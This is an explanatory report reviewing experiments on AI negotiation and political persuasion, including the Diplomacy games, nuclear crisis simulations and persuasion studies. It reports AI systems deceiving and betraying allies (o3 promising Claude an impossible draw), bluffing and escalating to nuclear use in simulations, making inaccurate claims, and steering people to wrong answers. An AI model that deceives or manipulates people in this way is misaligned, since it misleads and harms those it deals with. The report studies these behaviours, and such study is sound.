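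### Why a test score predicts some outcomes and not others

Part of the explanation is that counterparts react differently to the same behaviour. A firm opening offer may make a timid buyer give way and an irritable one walk out. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) measured how much the pairing matters in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*. They needed to see the same two people bargain more than once without remembering the previous time, so they used twins as stand-ins. While one twin haggled with a series of partners, the other haggled elsewhere with the partners' twins. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than the individuals did. However, individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation as the pairing did.

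Some people are consistently better negotiators than others. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a study in which nearly 150 business students negotiated with every other member of their group, each time in a different exercise. About 46 percent of the variation in scores was tied to the individual. But the program's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that intelligence did not significantly affect overall performance, and that creative people found inventive trades but did not score better than average overall. *Individual Differences in Negotiation* (2015), a review by the psychologist Hillary Elfenbein, finds that the most reliable predictors are positive expectations and comfort with negotiating, both of which people can change.

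Preparation matters too, and many exercises leave little room for it. In the haggling study, a sheet of instructions told each student the worst price to accept. A trade negotiator may have to spend months working out the equivalent figure with her own ministry. Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *From Preparation to Performance*, used a complex simulation that required a lot of planning. There, conscientious people planned more and won a larger share, although conscientiousness had predicted nothing in the 2013 meta-analysis. An AI system should have a large advantage in tasks like this, since it can read every earlier treaty on a subject before the first meeting.

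Most experiments also end when the parties agree, so they miss how trust affects later dealings. Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*, combined 64 studies and found that negotiators who expressed negative emotions tended to win more concessions but lost trust. Sharma (2015), in *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, adds that their counterparts were less willing to work with them again. An angry negotiator therefore looks skilful in a single exercise, but governments that share a border have to negotiate with each other repeatedly.

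### A competition between AI negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports the largest test of AI bargaining so far, which varied the instructions and kept the model the same. Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited people to write prompts for AI agents, which then bargained with one another in well over 100,000 negotiations. Another language model scored how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100.

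Warm agents reached deals more often, and warmth was one of the main predictors of success. Dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes. Warmth can benefit even a selfish negotiator. In a hypothetical case, an agent that wins 60 points per deal but reaches agreement only 70 percent of the time averages 42 points per negotiation, while one that wins 50 points per deal and reaches agreement 90 percent of the time averages 45.

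People show a similar pattern. In Sharma's laboratory and field studies, assertiveness and compassion both predicted how well people negotiated, even after he controlled for intelligence. However, nobody assigned the traits at random in his studies or in the AI one, so other differences could explain the results. Someone who thought of writing a warm prompt, for example, may also have written a better one in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a possible solution, which is to give AI negotiators set personalities and compare the results.

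The agents all used the same model, so the competition shows that negotiators with identical mathematical ability can get very different results, but not whether a better mathematician would have bargained better. Some successful prompts made the agent reason step by step before replying, and others were designed to trick the opponent into revealing its limits. An ambassador could use the first method openly, but trickery might end the talks.

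### Stronger and weaker models in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a stronger model gets better deals for the person it represents. Sixty-nine employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then advertised the items, bargained and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the actual goods.

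The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus had a clear advantage in the mixed markets. Its users completed about two more deals each. Across all four markets, where the average price was about $20, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

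The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as Opus users did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. A country with a weaker AI adviser might likewise be satisfied with a worse treaty.

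Instructions to bargain hard did not significantly affect how many items people sold or the prices they got, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. This only partly fits the MIT result, in which dominance helped agents claim value. However, the MIT prompts were written to win a competition, whereas Anthropic's employees gave brief instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes.

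Project Deal also seems to conflict with the research on people, in which intelligence did not improve haggling results. But the business students in that research were all fairly similar in ability, which could have hidden an effect of intelligence (range restriction), while Opus and Haiku differ greatly. The experiment is good evidence that a generally stronger model bargains better, but not that its mathematical skill is the reason.

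In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had AI agents shop for imaginary customers in a simulated market, while other agents represented the businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when they could easily find the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model, including the strongest, tended to accept the first proposal it received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from responding quickly as from offering better quality. Comparing two offers requires only simple arithmetic, so greater mathematical skill would probably not have fixed this problem.

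Bargaining in both markets is more like a small private sale than a peace negotiation. The agents traded for a few dollars, could walk away without penalty, and did not need a parliament to approve the price.

### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

Researchers who want something closer to international politics often use the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, making promises that the rules don't require them to keep, then reveal their moves simultaneously. An army usually needs support from another unit to drive out a defender, and early in the game that support often has to come from a neighbouring player.

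In November 2022 researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, presented an AI system called CICERO that could play the full game with people. It combined a language model with a separate planning program and worked in several steps:

1. It predicted what every player was likely to do, using the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planning program searched for moves that would do well against those predictions, while staying close to how people play.
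3. The language model wrote messages that fitted the chosen moves, for example by proposing a joint attack.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would give away its plans.

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game.

Later work found that CICERO's success, which had looked like a breakthrough in cooperation, came mainly from choosing good moves. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and her colleagues ran two dozen more games between CICERO and people, and analysed what the messages meant as well as who won. CICERO consistently outplayed the people on the board, but it was worse than they were at persuading and deceiving. A diplomat who could not persuade anyone would be unable to compensate with good moves in a board game, as CICERO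 did.

CICERO provides little evidence of a link with mathematics. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, and could not have proved an interesting theorem. CICERO learned from about 40,000 games between people and from practice against itself. It is an early example of an AI that reached a high level in a political game by training on that game, as the domain-by-domain view would predict.

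### General-purpose models at the same board

By 2025 language models could play Diplomacy without special training. That June, Alex Duffy and his colleagues at the media company Every had 18 models play against one another. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its allies. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to help by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed Claude. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win a game. In a later paper with a wider group of researchers, Duffy reported that larger models played best but smaller ones played adequately.

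The two winners were also among the best models of their time at competition mathematics, so these games fit the view that one general ability carries over. The games fit other explanations equally well, since both models were large and had learned to reason at length, and some of their opponents were much weaker. Claude's failures may have reflected its aims as much as its skill, since it was reluctant to lie. A negotiator who keeps promises does badly in a game that ends when someone wins, but might do well in trade talks that last twenty years.

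A game between models also doesn't test an AI against human players, as CICERO's games did. An AI that can fool another AI with an impossible draw might not fool an experienced human player, who would know the rules.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a leader could promise restraint while preparing an attack. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

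The models reasoned in detail about what their rivals believed and sometimes bluffed. They used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. None ever gave in, even when losing badly. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down.

GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost in games with no fixed end, but in games with a known final turn it escalated sharply and won about three quarters of the time. Escalation makes more sense in such games because nobody can retaliate after the final turn. Real crises also have deadlines, such as ultimatums, but states can still retaliate after the deadline.

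Mathematical skill did not predict the winner. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models at competition mathematics, won about two thirds of its games, more than either of the others. There were too few games to show that mathematics is useless in a crisis. The result also depends on counting territory gained as winning, as Payne's games did, but most governments would regard a crisis that ended in a nuclear exchange as a disaster for both sides.

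Payne's simulation included no human players for comparison. In a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, 214 national security experts played through an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Language models given the same crisis chose broadly similar responses, but differed significantly from the experts in particular actions and in how aggressive they were. Those models are now several generations old.

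### What the games leave out

The board game Diplomacy and the crisis simulation both have fixed rules, and every player knows what counts as winning. Foreign ministers often disagree with their own colleagues about what would count as a win. *More than a phase*, by Jang, Elfenbein and Bottom, draws on research in law, anthropology and international relations to describe what a full account of negotiation has to include. The parties plan before they bargain and carry out the agreement afterwards. Often more than two parties are involved, and each negotiator answers to people at several levels of an organisation or state.

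Those people can make a good trade impossible. In the island and mainland example, suppose each country already has half the fishing and half the slots, which gives each 50 points. Giving all the fishing to the island and all the slots to the mainland would raise the island to 80 points and the mainland to 70. But suppose the mainland's parliament, under pressure from fishing towns, refuses to give up any of its half of the fishing grounds. The island can then gain only by getting more slots, which are worth more to the mainland than anything the island could give up in return. No agreement the parliament would accept makes both sides better off, even though both negotiators can see that the full trade would.

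A skilled negotiator might still find a third issue, such as money to retrain the fishing crews. She would have to know which members of parliament could be persuaded and what they would want in return. None of the AI experiments tests this, because their players have no voters, cabinet or army that might disobey.

None of these tests varies mathematical skill alone, as an experiment with identical copies of one model would. Nobody has published a bargaining test of the models behind the 2026 proofs. These models might do much better than the older systems, but the experiments so far give no way to predict how much better.

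Most of the tests also lack experienced human negotiators. In a more realistic exercise, retired diplomats could represent two countries over several meetings, with an AI adviser assigned at random to some delegations. A separate group with its own instructions would have to approve any agreement, and the talks would resume after one side had a chance to cheat. Researchers would need about 175 negotiations with the adviser and 175 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3 standard deviation improvement in joint gains. That would be expensive but possible with simulated disputes. To run the experiment on real disputes, researchers would need governments to let them choose at random which talks got the adviser.

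## Political persuasion

Negotiators can offer something in return for agreement, but a politician trying to change a voter's mind usually has to rely on words. Many experiments on persuasion measure agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A persuader who raises average agreement from 50 to 58 while the control group stays at 50 has an effect of 8 points.

### What makes people persuasive

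Experience does not seem to teach political professionals which arguments work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), these professionals were no better than members of the public at judging how persuasive 172 messages on 21 issues were. Campaigning is a wicked learning environment in Hogarth's sense, because a campaigner who sends a leaflet to 50,000 homes never sees which votes it changed.

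Research on whether intelligence helps with persuasion is mostly about leadership. Simonton's theory, which Antonakis and colleagues tested on managers, gives a reason why a brilliant person might persuade few people. In one version, people accept the ideas of someone cleverer than they are, but only if they can follow those ideas, and Simonton put the largest workable gap at about one standard deviation of intelligence. On a bell curve, a speaker half a standard deviation above average could influence 38 percent of people, and one three standard deviations above average only about 2 percent. Allowing for criticism from cleverer rivals raises the most influential level of intelligence to 1.2 standard deviations above average, which is what Simonton predicted for leaders.

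The managers' ratings fitted this theory, but they do not show whether anyone changed their mind. The theory also assumes that clever speakers do not simplify what they say. A language model can rewrite the same argument for a professor or a ten-year-old, so the theory's limit may not apply to it.

Quick thinking may matter as well as deep thinking. *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which people who thought faster came across as more charismatic. Their speed did not predict how well they handled conflict or interpreted others' feelings.

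*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament to find skilled persuaders. Over four rounds, 1,154 British survey workers tried to change strangers' views on policy in 9,475 text conversations. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth back for a larger experiment, and 87 took part. These winners shifted views by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for survey workers chosen at random. Some of that difference may come from practice and pay, since the winners had already held about 13 conversations each and could earn much larger bonuses.

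The main paper does not report whether the winners were more intelligent than the losers, but it does show that persuasiveness varied little among people of the same group, which limits how much intelligence could matter. The pooled estimate of the standard deviation within groups was only 0.7 points, although the figures imply roughly 2 points among the tournament winners. If intelligence correlates with persuasiveness at 0.3, which is only a guess, someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence would move opinions by 0.3 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.6 points more than an average persuader, or by 1.8 points more if the larger figure is right. On these assumptions, even extraordinary intelligence would make less difference in a short text chat with a stranger than the 2.5 points between the winners and the random group.

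### Model size, training and instructions

AI systems differ much more from one another than these people did, and researchers can change one feature of a system at a time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published three such experiments in the journal Science in 2025. They had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and an average conversation lasted nine minutes. These were the effects of changing the model, its training or its instructions:

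| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by their predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3, possibly chance |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about equal in size, so the 3.5 points must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. But OpenAI does not publish the details of this training, which may also have improved many other skills.

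In their own training, the researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024, although a model that size could not prove an interesting theorem.

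The domain-by-domain view predicts this kind of result. Opinion surveys give feedback within minutes, which makes persuasion in a chat much easier to train than peacemaking. Supporters of general ability can point out that, among models trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, ten times as much computing brought a reliable gain of 1.8 points with no extra practice in persuasion. Choosing among replies also added much less for the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points.

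The most persuasive systems all made many factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

The claims also became less reliable. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81 percent of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers'. But only 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent otherwise. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30 percent of claims inaccurate.

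False claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. A version of Llama instructed to make things up made more false claims than the version with ordinary instructions to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Even so, a government that chose an AI spokesman for its persuasiveness might end up with an inaccurate one.

### Persuasion and mathematics in the same models

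*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured the share of participants who ended up agreeing with the chatbot's position.

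In the August 2025 experiment, a conversation with a model about tuition raised support by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, conversations raised support by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the video on that issue with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from an earlier experiment, arriving at 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the participants.

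The comparison with videos favours the models, because a typical chatbot wrote 614 words, about four times as many as a speaker can fit into a minute, and could answer objections. The result is still useful to campaigners, who choose between videos and chatbots as they are, but it does not show that the models argue better than the people who write the videos.

The second experiment, in November 2025, allows a rough comparison with mathematics. The last column of this table shows the score that each developer reported on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, without tools such as a calculator or code:

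| Model | Average persuasive effect | With plain instructions | With instructions to use facts | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 92% |

The most persuasive model had the lowest mathematics score. Claude's low mathematics ranking is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the models most typical of Anthropic were relatively weak at very hard mathematics. Grok 4 was the least persuasive, although its developer, xAI, had reported a score of 50.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had scored about half that a few months earlier.

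Four models are too few to establish that mathematical ability and persuasiveness are unrelated. All four were also excellent at competition mathematics, and such a narrow range of ability could hide a link. The models had time to reason at length on the AIME, but may have reasoned less before replying in a chat. Still, if mathematical ability were the main source of persuasiveness, Claude would probably not have been the most persuasive.

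The ranking also depended on the instructions, with GPT-5 first under plain instructions and last when told to use facts. Telling it to use facts lowered its persuasive effect by more than 9 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models. A ranking that one paragraph of instructions can reverse is unlikely to reflect a deep difference in intelligence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main reason is that an older Claude model only matched campaign advertisements in a similar experiment. That is some evidence for the general view, but the companies also changed how their models talk to people between those versions. Better conversation training could have produced the improvement without better reasoning.

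### AI against champion debaters

Survey workers have no professional training in persuasion, even if they win a tournament, so the tournament's organisers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. They could earn prizes of up to £1,000. Strangers then held text conversations with a debater, another human persuader or an AI system, without being told which. In its experiments on opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found these differences:

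| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their own conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Eight hours of coaching brought no statistically clear improvement. The AI's 4.6-point lead before coaching comes from an analysis that pools several experiments. When the lead is measured separately within each experiment, it fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 after coaching.

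None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below that average. This is strong evidence that AI persuades better than skilled people in text, although experienced politicians and salespeople might have done better than debaters.

However, the AI could write much faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore ran a slower version that waited about 92 seconds before each message and wrote about 55 words. This version's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6.

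### Ability, training or volume

The test with the slowed AI gives the best evidence of why the AI outperformed experts. If it had won by reasoning better than the debaters, it should have kept some of its lead when both sides wrote equally short messages at the same speed. It kept none, so its lead seems to come from writing more text.

Volume explains only part of this result. To match world-class debaters at their own length and speed, the AI had to choose good arguments and understand what the other person had said. Producing 294 relevant words in a second also takes a great deal of knowledge. General ability may therefore have brought the AI to the experts' level, with speed accounting for its lead over them.

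The experiment's rules increased the AI's advantage in speed, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or begin typing before the other person had replied. A real campaign worker with a file of good answers might write much faster. But developers train language models to give long answers, so strict length limits may have lowered the quality of the AI's writing as well as the quantity.

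Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims matters most for persuasion. Across 13 groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variance in persuasive effect. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Accuracy mattered less, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

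But this account has a hard time explaining the coached debaters. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies a total of about 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them more skilfully.

In the American experiments, citing sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as calling their representative. That may be because the chatbot made such appeals mostly to people who already seemed convinced.

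Specific training explains some of the differences between AI systems, as the small Llama model shows. It does not fully explain AI's lead over people, because commercial models with no known training to win political arguments beat the debaters. None of these experiments varied mathematics training alone, so they cannot show whether it contributed. They also ended before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and nobody has published a persuasion test of the models behind those proofs.

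### From opinions to actions

A campaign often needs people to act, and the arguments that change opinions may not be the ones that produce action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

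Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. They still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. This may explain the difference, since someone who already opposes nuclear weapons, for example, needs a reason to sign now more than further information about them.

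Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a model's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other. In the experiment with 15, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.55. A moderate link is still possible, but ranking models by how much they change opinions is a poor guide to which would get more signatures.

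AI also persuaded people to donate more money than human canvassers did. In the last of the experiments that included debaters and canvassers, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for Save the Children. The firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much. The canvassers had to work by text, so they couldn't use their voices and faces, which help them at a front door.

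### Acting against one's own interest

These results are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The canvassers were trained, but the donations do not directly test the prediction because giving 20 pence to a children's charity involves little sacrifice.

A quiz experiment came closer to causing people a real loss, because it paid them for correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had a partner try to steer people towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People working alone got 70.2 percent right. That fell to 62.4 percent when a human partner argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, a drop about twice as large.

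The human persuaders in the quiz were survey workers offered a bonus for success, not trained professionals. The quiz takers were also trying to serve their own interests. They lost money because they believed something false, not because Claude talked them into a sacrifice they understood.

People also became warier. Claude's success rate fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' rate stayed level. Claude's rate fell more sharply after people had recognised an attempt to mislead them. An AI that tried to talk someone into a series of sacrifices might meet the same resistance.

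In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 3 Pro promote particular policies, investments or food supplements to people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the 10,101 participants read information cards instead of talking to the model. In the financial task, people who talked to Gemini were more likely to stake a bonus of about £1 on their investment plan. In the health task, they were not significantly more likely to spend their bonus on the supplement.

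Even the financial result does not show that people acted against their interests. The researchers told participants that the stake might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, investing £1 would return about £1.17 on average, so accepting would be reasonable for anyone willing to take a small risk. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they kept the stakes low because ethics rules out causing participants real harm. The study also had no human persuaders for comparison.

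No experiment has yet combined trained human rivals with a sacrifice that people understood and would regret. AI won both the donation test, which included such rivals, and the quiz, which involved a loss. These results make the prediction doubtful for small sums and for deception about facts. The prediction remains open for large sacrifices, because people have more reason to check what they hear when their savings or safety are at stake. A fairer test could give people £10 and ask AI systems and professional salespeople to sell them a £5 lottery ticket clearly labelled as worth £3 on average. The researchers could refund every loss afterwards.

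### How far the effects reach outside experiments

All these experiments used paid participants, and most of the effects came from conversations of about ten minutes. Few voters would choose to spend that long arguing about the minimum wage with a campaign's chatbot. People who would never join an online survey may also respond differently.

The effects fade too. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters, researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. Claude's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

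Real campaigns have struggled to persuade voters. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, by Kalla and Broockman, draws on field experiments with real advertising, letters and visits. In an earlier analysis, from 2018, they pooled 49 such experiments and estimated that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact early in a campaign sometimes persuaded voters at first, but the effect faded by election day.

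Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides. The AI experiments mostly concerned single policies, on which people may have weaker views. A chatbot that changes someone's mind about college tuition might therefore not change their vote. But the old results do not prove that AI campaigns will fail, because an AI, unlike a leaflet, can answer each voter's own objections.

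The number of people who take part may matter more than the skill of the persuader. If one voter in twenty had a conversation as effective as those in the follow-up, average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.6 points (12.9 / 20) immediately, but by only 0.1 points after several months. Repeated conversations might add to the effect, but nobody has tested this over a whole campaign. If the other side used an equally persuasive model on as many voters, much of the change would cancel out.
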